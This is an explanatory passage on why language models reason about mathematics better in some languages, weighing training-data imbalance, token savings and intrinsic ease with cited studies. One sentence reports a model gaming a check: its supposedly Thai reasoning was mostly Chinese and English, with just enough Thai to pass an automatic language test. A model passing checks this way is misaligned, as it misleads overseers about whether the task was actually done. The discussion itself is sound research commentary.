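Unequal training data best explains why models do mathematics better in some languages than in others. It accounts for the exam questions that went better in Chinese, for Jinnai's failure to get Japanese from a model trained on too little of it, and for the larger gaps in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. When training rewards only accuracy, nothing holds the model to the user's language. When *Think Natively* (2025) removed the language reward from its training method, accuracy rose and the model answered every question in English. Keeping the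 reward doesn't always solve the problem. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model whose supposedly Thai reasoning was full of Chinese and English, with just enough Thai to pass an automatic check.

Saving tokens probably plays a smaller part. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" takes QwQ one token while the Chinese equivalents take two, and *ExpLang* (2026) found that letting a model choose its language during training shortened its reasoning without making it less accurate. But saving tokens would explain higher accuracy only if the longer trace ran into a length limit.

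It is harder to show that some problems are intrinsically easier in one language. *x1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 3 to 9% of grade-school problems by reasoning in another language after failing in English. A second attempt in English would also have solved some of them by luck, so the result should be compared with a second English attempt. A stronger test would be to train a model on equal amounts of the same texts in two languages, then look for any remaining difference. The nearest human equivalents are people who learned both languages before they learned arithmetic and speak both equally well. In studies of simple multiplication, their brain responses were the same in both languages, except for subtle differences when the problems were presented very quickly.
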